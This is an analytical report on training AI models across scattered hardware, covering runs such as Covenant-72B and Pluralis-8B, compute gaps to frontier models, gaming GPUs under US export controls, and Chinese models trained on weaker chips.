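| Rule for the syncer | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Update as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
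| Update after one reports, with a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Ignoring the slow groups kept every chip busy but lowered the model's quality. The grace period restored the quality without any idle time. In another test, some groups joined for only part of the training, as if they were free only at night. Raising the number of groups from four to 16 during those periods cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for standard training.

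In the largest real test, eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States trained a model of 12 billion parameters over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes these speeds as achievable with existing connections between data centres. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than standard training over the same links. The paper acknowledges that the second comparison is somewhat contrived, because anyone who planned standard training across regions would reserve more bandwidth.

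Google's announcement also gives three headline comparisons, two of which come from simulations:

| Measure | Standard training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed needed | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s | Simulated, eight data centres |
| Share of time in useful work | 27% | 88% | Simulated, 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year |
| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training |

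The link speeds are for training a 5-billion-parameter model on chips that compute 95% of the time. The lower figure also depends on using 4-bit values. With 16-bit values, the required speed rises to 3.3 Gbit/s. The 27% is for standard training that stops whenever a chip fails. In the same simulation, software that continues with the remaining chips already reaches 58%, so the gain over good current practice is about half the headline gain.

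This was all data-centre hardware. Each group consisted of matching TPUs with fast links among them, and the syncer ran on reliable machines that Google controlled. Even the slowest link was more than 30 times as fast as a home upload line. A group that returned after a long failure had to download the model and its running averages from another group within 24 steps.

The two TPU generations were also close in speed, whereas an A100 in Ryabinin and colleagues' tests would have done about nine times as much work as a T4 on a perfect network. A developer can even out such gaps by grouping more of the slow chips together, but the group then needs enough fast links to work as one.

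A laboratory with older data-centre GPUs at several sites could use Google's method with little change. An owner of gaming cards would first have to join dozens or hundreds of them into a group that holds the model. Methods for doing that over slow links have so far produced models of about 8 billion parameters.

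## How large are the models trained on scattered hardware so far?

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026, is the largest publicly known model to have finished training over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Its participants used data-centre servers. Training runs on consumer cards have been much smaller, and groups that announced larger models in 2026 either stopped after a short test or had not begun training by August.

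### The completed runs

A standard formula estimates the computation in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the forward pass does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass takes twice as much work, which adds four more operations. For Covenant-72B this gives:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

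The table gives the formula's results for the main runs and for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on its own cluster and released in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, with four answers per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chips | Who could join | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | Approved participants | 32.7% |
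| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Data-centre GPUs | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | About 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | Anyone | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 135 B200s at a time | Anyone with eight B200s | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus the company's own | Anyone who passed the entry checks | – |
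| LLaMA-2-70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | One company's cluster | Meta only | 65.6% |

The MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the models with the same software. Pluralis judged its two runs, Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-8B, mainly by training loss.

More computation did not always produce a better model. Nous Research's Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, while LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model in Meta's 2023 family, scored 41.7% with less than a third of the computation. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that the Consilience run had verified that training over internet connections works, and that the company would now move "from provability to performance". According to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company's next production model on the same network started from an existing open-weight model with 36 billion parameters. This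 repurposing avoids most of the training that Consilience was meant to test.

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, makes the method look better. Epoch AI estimates that it performs about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model Alibaba trained with a similar amount of computation around the same time. If so, the early internet runs may have scored poorly more because they used little computation than because their links were slow.

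### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B's participants, each with a server of at least eight B200s, trained alone for 20 minutes at a time before exchanging updates. At least 70 took part over the whole run, but no more than 20 could contribute to any one round. The average round had 16.9 servers, or about 135 B200s, which is fewer than the 144 GPUs in two of the racks that Microsoft installs in its data centres.

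The exchange took 70 seconds on average, over connections of at most 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. The chips were therefore computing for 94.5% of each round, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size. Lidin and colleagues call this figure "compute utilization", but it measures only how much of the time the chips did not spend waiting for the network. The share of peak speed that they achieved was much lower:

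192 sequences × 2,048 tokens × 30 steps ≈ 11.8 million tokens per server in each round

11.8 million × 6 × 72 billion ≈ 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP

5.1 × 10^18 ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Eight B200s peak at about 18 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the servers ran at about 22% of their peak. That is a little below the 30% Epoch AI assumes for a very large run in a data centre.

At 16.9 servers per round, the 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B*, an account of a rival system, that renting such a server cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026. At that price, the whole run would cost about $1.6 million.

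Because strangers could join, the organisers needed a way to reject bad work. A program called a validator applied each participant's update to the model and measured whether the model's error fell on a small sample of text. It also checked whether the update helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. If it did not, the participant received a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work. The validator chose the best updates for each round, and participants earned cryptocurrency for useful contributions. About 24 servers submitted updates in an average round, so there were usually some in reserve when one dropped out.

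Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, so a run over the internet can produce a model comparable to a good one from 2023. The scores do not show that scattering the hardware did not reduce quality, because the two runs differed in much more than their hardware. Covenant AI trained on newer web text and finished with 14 billion tokens of selected material that included instructions, code and mathematics. The models also used different tokenizers and training recipes. Better data could have hidden a loss in quality from the slow links, though Meta used almost twice as many tokens.

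Covenant-72B also did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on five of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran on the untuned models. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully control these comparisons, and attribute the lower scores mainly to data and training recipes. Controlled tests, which also train the same model on the same text in one data centre, have been run only with much smaller models.

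Matching a score from 2023 is also a modest goal in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (*ImportAI 449*, 2026) that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) attributes Covenant-72B to a few dozen anonymous participants "on home internet connections". Only the connection speeds were within reach of a household. The servers used B200 GPUs, each with a TPP of about 36,000, far above the limit for case-by-case licences to China. Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence that data-centre GPUs in many places can work together, but it provides very little evidence about what a buyer who cannot get such chips could do.

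### Runs with consumer cards

Pluralis Research, whose method splits a model by layers, has come closest to training on ordinary hardware. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes the company's first public run, Node0-7.5B. Over three weeks, 303 active participants contributed more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Many had less than 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth. Machines dropped out so often that some could average their results with only 10% of their peers. The model's loss still followed that of a comparable run on a central cluster, but training stopped after about five tokens per parameter. Charles and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter in their experiments, so Node0 tested only the early part of a run.

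Pluralis-8B was trained on far more tokens for its size, almost 60 per parameter, over 40 days in 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run. For each unit of peak computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a group of H100s in a data centre. The final loss was close to that of a central reference run. This comparison is better controlled than the one between Covenant-72B and LLaMA-2-70B, but the model is an eighth of the size.

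Most of the computing power, however, probably came from Pluralis's own machines rather than from volunteers. A May 2026 snapshot of the company's public dashboard shows a total peak of 28,420 trillion operations per second, 92% of it from those machines. The total equals the listed speed of about 29 H100s, and the contributors' share equals little more than two. The proportions may have differed at other times, but the count of 330 contributors is misleading about who did the work.

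The company also screened the contributors. Exchanges failed more often in tests at 50 and 100 Mbit/s, so it required 200 Mbit/s and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. A central service checked each machine's memory, connection and software, and assigned it to the part of the model that needed more machines. The service could also restrict the run to certain types of card. In separate tests on a model of 1 billion parameters, training tolerated a tenfold difference in machine speed, but the model got worse when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the exchanges.

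Pluralis has since briefly trained a larger model. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a September 2026 run that trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, which the company describes as a systems test. By the formula above, the run took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the computation for Pluralis-8B.

### What became of the larger announcements

The most ambitious plan for 2026, a model with a trillion parameters, came from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency and had hosted the Covenant-72B run. Covenant AI left the network in April. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of trying to regain control over the project. Other participants restarted the training software from its public code, and Steeves' new project, Teutonic, took Covenant's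 place on the network. TAO Daily quotes Steeves as promising, "We are going to train 1 Trillion", and BlockEden.xyz gave the target date as mid-to-late May 2026.

Training a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would require 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, at 20 training tokens per parameter. At the average speed of the Covenant-72B run, that would take more than 50 years. A mixture-of-experts model would need much less computation, but still far more than the network had done.

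Teutonic finished an 8.6-billion-parameter model in August. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants took turns improving the current best version, and a new version replaced it only if its errors on a sample of text were clearly smaller. The competition ran for 70 days and produced 203 successive winners. The model's reported MMLU score was 75.3%, higher than Covenant-72B's. Nobody has reproduced the result, and the developers have not documented whether the training text contained test questions.

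Even if the score is right, it is little evidence that weak chips can be combined to train a model. Each participant could train a version alone, on any hardware, so different participants' chips didn't need to work together on any training step. The amount of computation used to produce the model is also unknown.

Teutonic's next model is designed to have 110 billion parameters, about a ninth of the original goal, and to use roughly 7.3 billion of them for each token. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* reproduces the developers' description from August 2026, when the parameters still had random values and training had not begun.

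Other groups have briefly trained very large models over the internet. Macrocosmos split a model with 100 billion parameters, Orion-100B, among 48 A100s in five American data centres. Cruz reports that the chips averaged 31% of their peak speed during training, about 65% of what neighbouring chips with fast links would have reached. The company stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 700 times less than Covenant-72B, although Orion-100B was the larger model. At 9,000 tokens per second, training on 20 tokens per parameter would have taken seven years.

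Cruz argues that this design opens training to more people because each participant needs only one GPU. The 16 A100s that hold one copy of the model cost $20 an hour, while the eight B200s in a Covenant server cost $50. But the A100s have little more than a quarter of the B200s' peak speed, so they cost over 40% more for the same speed. Orion-100B also used trusted data-centre chips of the same type. Macrocosmos plans to test mixed hardware, unknown participants and consumer cards.

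0G, another blockchain company, has advertised a system for training a 107-billion-parameter model, but presents it as a software demonstration. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-connected machines in May 2026. Parameter counts are a poor measure of such tests because a developer can set up a huge model and train it for only an hour.

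Academic experiments remain much smaller. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters across several universities. They conclude that uneven hardware, unreliable links and incompatible network rules remain unsolved at the scale open participation would need.

Prime Intellect has had more success with reinforcement learning, in which an already trained model improves by generating many answers and learning from those that score well. Its INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 machines to adapt an existing model of 32 billion parameters. Generating answers took four times as much computing power as updating the model. This step is inference, which suits scattered hardware much better than training a model from scratch does. However, the company trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, on a central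 cluster.

### The gap to the largest models

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used. But internet runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, so a 1,000-fold gap would close in five years and a 2,000-fold gap in five and a half. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, or mid-2031.

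Internet training has fallen behind that trend in 2026. A 20-fold increase would have produced a run of at least 10^24 FLOP by December, or 10^25 FLOP starting from the top of Epoch AI's range. The largest run is still Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute grew eightfold in the about 15 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than at the frontier.

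The leading developers do not publish how much computation they use to train their newest models. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year, continued from about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, gives 3 × 10^27 FLOP for late 2026. Epoch AI also thinks a one-gigawatt data centre could supply that much computation for a training run. On that estimate, the largest training run over the internet used about 6,000 times less computation than the frontier, so the gap has grown. But a year is a short time to judge by, and one large run could still put internet training back on its earlier trend.

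The difference in speed may also be larger than Epoch AI calculated. It estimated that the network that trained Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centres. At that speed, the run would have taken six days. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply that it took 81 days, at an average of about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is more than 4,000 times slower than those data centres. Epoch AI's estimate was probably closer to the chips' peak speed than to the speed they achieved.

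### How much computing power could a network gather?

Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to stop internet training runs from growing. It calculates that better compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times larger, with 64 times the computation. Sending updates while the chips keep computing could double the size again and quadruple the computation. Both steps combined would allow about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although nobody has tested them together at that scale.

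Epoch AI's doubts are about how many chips a network could attract. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power in late 2025, and each of the largest data centres held less than 2% of it. Much of the rest may sit idle at times, but a network would have to persuade many separate owners to contribute. Epoch AI therefore looked at how large other scattered networks had become.

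Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at that rate for 100 days gives:

2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is similar to the computation used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3, but only about 1/150 of the estimated frontier of late 2026. It is also a generous figure, because model training does not split into separate jobs as protein simulations do. If training across 10,000 groups takes six times the computation, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, the result would match a run of only 3 × 10^24 FLOP in one data centre.

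A comparison with Bitcoin gives a higher upper limit. Epoch AI values the equipment that runs the Bitcoin network at about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison covers only money, because Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train models. It assumes that AI networks could attract as much investment as the largest cryptocurrency and spend it as efficiently as a company building a single site.

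Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that internet runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold and that the current growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, the growth would run out sooner, since a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Both are well short of the five and a half years needed to catch up with the frontier. By mid-2031, frontier runs growing at their past rate would have reached about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, over 1,000 times the Bitcoin ceiling. Cheaper and faster chips would raise that ceiling, and the frontier may slow down, but both would have to change a great deal for internet runs to catch up.

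Frontier companies have little reason to help close the gap, because they can afford data centres that train more efficiently. Epoch AI expects internet training to remain limited to smaller companies and thinks they are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. It still expects their models to improve as chips and methods improve. A network the size of Folding@home could eventually produce a model comparable to the leading models of 2023, though the frontier may be far ahead by then.

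## How much training could gaming GPUs support?

Networks of volunteers have to recruit many owners and cope with slow home connections. A company or state laboratory could avoid both problems by buying gaming GPUs itself and joining them with fast cables in one building. In theory, about 12,000 of them could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. US export law restricts gaming GPUs much less than data-centre GPUs, so they are an obvious choice for a Chinese developer to combine in this way.

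### How export law treats gaming GPUs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies chips partly by their intended market, so a chip designed or marketed for data centres can need a licence at a much lower TPP than a gaming GPU. NVIDIA uses the same basic chip in the RTX 4090 gaming card and the L40 data-centre GPU, so the distinction depends on the product and its customers as much as on the chip itself.

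A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China unless the exporter can use an exception. *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, a section of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) export regulations, contains two. NAC covers exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It excludes items that meet the main threshold and were designed or marketed for data centres, so a gaming card can qualify but an H200 can't. The exporter has to notify BIS in advance, and BIS can respond by requiring a licence. ACA covers certain transactions without notice, including some transfers within China. When BIS revised the exceptions in April 2024, it explained that neither is open to buyers in Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba or Syria.

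Although the exception exists, NVIDIA has sold weaker versions of its best gaming cards in China since the end of 2023:

| Card | Launch | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D, for China | 2023 | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D, for China | 2025 | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
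| RTX 5090 D v2, for China | 2025 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 D at 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving that to remove the sparsity speedup and multiplying by 4 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,750, which is 1% below the limit. The chip measures about 750 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.3. A data-centre product with the same figures would need a licence. The RTX 5090 D v2 followed a few months after US officials began to restrict some chips by memory bandwidth. It matches the first version's arithmetic speed but has a quarter less memory and a quarter less memory bandwidth.

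For a time, these cards were the fastest chips that NVIDIA could freely sell in China, at least by TPP. Del Sozzo et al. (2026) studied 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs and calculated that the best one available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one that the 2025 rules let NVIDIA export. The study excludes gaming cards, and including the RTX 5090 D would cut the ratio to about 12. But TPP alone overstates the gaming card's advantage, because the exportable data-centre GPU, the H20, had 96 GB of memory and read it more than twice as fast.

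The rules changed twice in 2026, but neither change was aimed at gaming cards. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the rules for licence applications, but not the licence exceptions. The full RTX 5090 is far below the limits in the January rule, so officials would review an application to export it from the United States to China case by case. The November rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster. It covers "advanced computing items", which include the fastest gaming cards, though exceptions may still apply to them. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to close off remote access to restricted chips through data centres in third countries.

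Chinese policy can also limit supply, though in June 2026 the Chinese card maker Colorful denied that China had ever banned the RTX 5090 D v2 and was launching a new model of it (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*).

### A gaming card next to an H200

The RTX 4090's peak of 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s follows from NVIDIA's specifications. The card has 512 units for multiplying tables of numbers, about as many as an H100, but each performs 256 operations per clock tick instead of 1,024:

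512 units × 256 operations × 2.52 billion ticks per second ≈ 330 trillion FLOP/s

The speeds in this table are for 16-bit numbers, without sparsity, and the link speeds count both directions.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 330 trillion FLOP/s | 419 trillion FLOP/s | 989.5 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
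| Fastest link to other GPUs | 64 GB/s (PCIe) | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 900 GB/s (NVLink) |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W |
| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch | Tens of thousands of dollars |

The RTX 5090 has 42% of the H200's speed and 37% of its memory bandwidth, but only 23% of its memory and 14% of its link speed, which matter most when chips have to work together.

If an H200 costs $30,000, RTX 5090s at their launch price provide about six times as much listed speed per dollar. This comparison is rough because NVIDIA does not usually publish prices for its best data-centre GPUs, as Del Sozzo et al. note. Shops also often charge more than the launch price for the RTX 5090, which reduces its advantage.

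Data-centre GPUs are also improving faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that their 16-bit speed has grown by 62% a year, while the RTX 5090 is only 27% faster than the RTX 4090, which came out more than two years earlier. There is a similar difference in memory. Data-centre GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor, while gaming cards use cheaper GDDR memory. Among the data-centre GPUs in the study, some of which use GDDR, HBM bandwidth grew about 14 percentage points a year faster than GDDR bandwidth.

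### Counting the cards

Rearranging the formula for total FLOP gives the number of cards:

cards = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

At 30% utilisation, one RTX 4090 performs this much computation in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

3.3 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 8.64 million ≈ 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP

Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 11,700 cards, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take ten times as many. The next table also gives the results at 10% utilisation. Its figures are based on eight cards per server and include only the cards' own power and launch price.

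| Total computation | Utilisation | Cards | Servers | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 30% | 11,700 | 1,460 | 5.3 MW | $19 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 35,100 | 4,400 | 16 MW | $56 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30% | 117,000 | 14,600 | 53 MW | $187 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10% | 351,000 | 43,800 | 158 MW | $561 million |

If the rest of the servers and the cooling add 50% to the cards' power draw, the totals range from 8 to 237 MW. These are upper estimates, since cards draw less than their maximum power while waiting for data. A Chinese buyer who could get only the RTX 5090 D v2, whose peak is about 297 trillion FLOP/s, would need about 11% more cards than the table shows.

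The same run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3,900 H200s at 30% utilisation. They would draw half as much power as the gaming cards and cost about $117 million at $30,000 each. Even at 10% utilisation, the gaming cards themselves would cost less than the H200s. But they would need nine times as many servers and a correspondingly larger network, which could use up much of the saving.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI assumes 30% for large runs on data-centre GPUs. The Pluralis-8B network was 63% as efficient as a group of H100s, so if the H100s ran at 30%, the network ran at about 19%. At 19% utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP training run would need about 18,500 cards. However, the Pluralis-8B run was small and relied mostly on the company's own machines.

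A model that needs 10^25 FLOP would be much harder to spread over gaming cards. With 20 tokens of text per parameter, the formula from the previous section gives a model of about 290 billion parameters. At eight bytes per parameter, training one copy takes about 2,300 GB of memory, which would fill 97 RTX 4090s in 13 servers or 17 H200s in three servers. With gaming cards, far more of the traffic would have to travel between servers, and the slower links there would lower utilisation.

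If each card failed once a year, as Google DeepMind assumed for its own chips, a cluster of 117,000 cards would have about 320 failures a day, compared with about 107 for 39,000 H200s with the same combined peak speed.

### A forecast from 2024

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many cards a determined buyer could collect. Grunewald wrote it in May 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The study combines simulations of how many cards a Chinese "stockpiler" could buy with a review of the technical literature and interviews with experts in distributed computing.

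The simulations run to 2035 and cover three scenarios. In the baseline, the stockpiler imports cards legally and buys few enough to avoid provoking tighter rules. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on gaming cards stays much the same. In the "massive investment" scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and still has broad access to the market. IAPS uses this as an upper bound and finds it implausible, because BIS would probably react to imports on that scale. The third scenario assumes better enforcement, which reduces legal access and forces the stockpiler to rely partly on smuggling.

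IAPS concludes that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly a factor of three. The cards could replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, match the computation IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. They would still fall short of the frontier and provide at most about a fifth of the computing power IAPS expected from AI chips made in China.

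The card counts above make the GPT-4 forecast plausible. A GPT-4-sized run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take some 23,000 RTX 4090s running for 100 days at 30% utilisation, far fewer cards than IAPS thought a stockpiler could get. A million cards would produce 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, or 2.9 × 10^26 at 10% utilisation. Epoch AI's trend puts frontier runs in late 2026 at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so even a million cards would fall short by a factor of about 3.5 to 10, and the frontier would advance further while a buyer collected them.

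IAPS also estimated that a data-centre GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, rising to about five times in 2035. These factors already include the difference in peak speed, so multiplying them by the H100's threefold peak-speed advantage over the RTX 4090 would count the same gap twice. For this pair of chips, a factor of three implies roughly equal utilisation. In my 10% rows, an H100 at 30% utilisation is nine times as fast as an RTX 4090, which is much more pessimistic about gaming cards than IAPS's estimate.

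The study is optimistic about utilisation because it judges that a substantial engineering effort could manage the problems with driver software, the shape of the cards and the lack of manufacturer support. It expects the loss of speed to come mainly from the cards' lower peak speed and memory bandwidth. No publicly known training run has tested this with tens of thousands of gaming cards.

### What has happened since

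The gap between the two kinds of chip has grown at least as fast as IAPS expected. The B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, has 5.4 times the peak speed of an RTX 5090, and NVIDIA began selling both in volume around the start of 2025. That ratio already exceeded the factor IAPS forecast for 2035, though the two are not strictly comparable, because IAPS forecast training speed and may have had a more typical data-centre GPU than the B200 in mind. The gaming cards made for China have fallen further behind than the RTX 5090, because NVIDIA has kept them just below a TPP of 4,800.

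IAPS's forecast for GPT-5 is harder to check because OpenAI released the model in 2025 without publishing how much computation it took to train. The comparison with Chinese-made chips is also uncertain because it depends on a forecast of Chinese production. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's capacity in 2025 was only 5.3% of NVIDIA's. If Chinese production stays below IAPS's forecast, a stock of gaming cards would be larger by comparison.

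The study was right that the appeal of gaming cards would depend on what else Chinese developers could get. Besides domestic chips, it listed smuggled data-centre GPUs and foreign cloud services as alternatives. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The median estimate equals the peak speed of about two million RTX 4090s. Smuggling may therefore already have supplied as much computing power as a very successful ten-year effort to collect gaming cards would, in chips that work together far better.

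Since January 2026, Chinese companies have also had some chance of buying H200s under licence. Each H200 has more than three times the peak speed of an RTX 5090 D v2 and almost six times its memory. A developer that could buy H200s would have little reason to build a large training cluster from gaming cards, unless the US government issued too few licences or withdrew them. Gaming cards might still be useful to developers that can't get H200s, such as those on BIS's list of restricted organisations.

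### Gaming cards in AI servers

Evidence that Chinese developers use gaming cards for AI comes mostly from the press. IAPS cites reports that Chinese workshops were rebuilding the cards for AI work and data centres, and that resellers were stockpiling them. It concludes that Chinese users were probably running small or moderate AI workloads on gaming cards in 2024. This is consistent with what the cards do well, since a single card or server can run or adapt a smaller model without a fast network. The reports do not show that anyone has trained a large model on gaming cards.

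In October 2026, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme* (Connor, 2026) reported that US prosecutors had accused a Californian technology executive of smuggling NVIDIA servers worth more than $300 million to China. The charges are still allegations, and although the case names the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090, both gaming cards, this does not establish that the cards were inside the servers or that the buyers wanted them for AI.

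The American retailer Micro Center now asks RTX 5090 buyers for ID and a declaration that they will not export the card, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). Federal guidance on diversion encourages such checks, but no federal rule appears to require these particular ones. In 2024, IAPS recommended closer checks on exporters and distributors, which handle far more cards than a shop does.

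### Keeping or dropping the distinction

IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and gaming chips for now, because it knew of no purely technical definition that chip designers could not work around. The RTX 5090 D, with a TPP 50 points below the limit, illustrates the difficulty. IAPS still wanted BIS to replace the distinction eventually, and to refuse exceptions for restricted organisations and for any future gaming card well suited to large AI workloads. It also advised manufacturers to make the two kinds of product more different.

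Stricter limits on gaming cards would affect millions of people who only play games and would do little about small clusters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes AI chips that could enforce rules on their own use, but would exempt personal devices and let small clusters run any computation, as long as they are no larger than about what malicious users could build from consumer chips anyway.

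A cluster for a 10^25 FLOP training run is well above that size. It would need at least 1,460 servers and perhaps 8 MW of power, so its owner would have to run an industrial site and buy far more cards than any household needs. BIS could therefore watch for bulk orders of gaming cards without restricting sales of single cards.

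## What have Chinese developers built with weaker chips?

Chinese companies have trained several large models on weaker chips than their American competitors use. The best-known runs used data-centre hardware, not gaming GPUs. Compared with NVIDIA's H100, its H800 has slower links between chips, and its H20 does arithmetic much more slowly. Huawei's Ascend processors are slower than NVIDIA's newest chips and have less mature software.

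The table uses the same formula as for the runs over the internet, 6 × parameters × tokens, with the developers' own figures. All five are mixture-of-experts models, so the calculation counts only the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Developer and date | Chips for the main training run | Parameters (in use per token) | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | Tencent, November 2024 | H20s | 389 billion (52 billion) | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
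| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, April 2026 | Not Chinese-made | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan, June 2026 | About 50,000 Chinese-made chips | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Xing 4 | China Telecom, November 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 285 billion (17 billion) | – | – |

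### DeepSeek-V3: slower links

The first US controls, in October 2022, limited both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed in the number formats that AI uses but cut NVLink from 900 to 400 GB per second. A year later the US changed the criteria, and the H800 needed a licence too.

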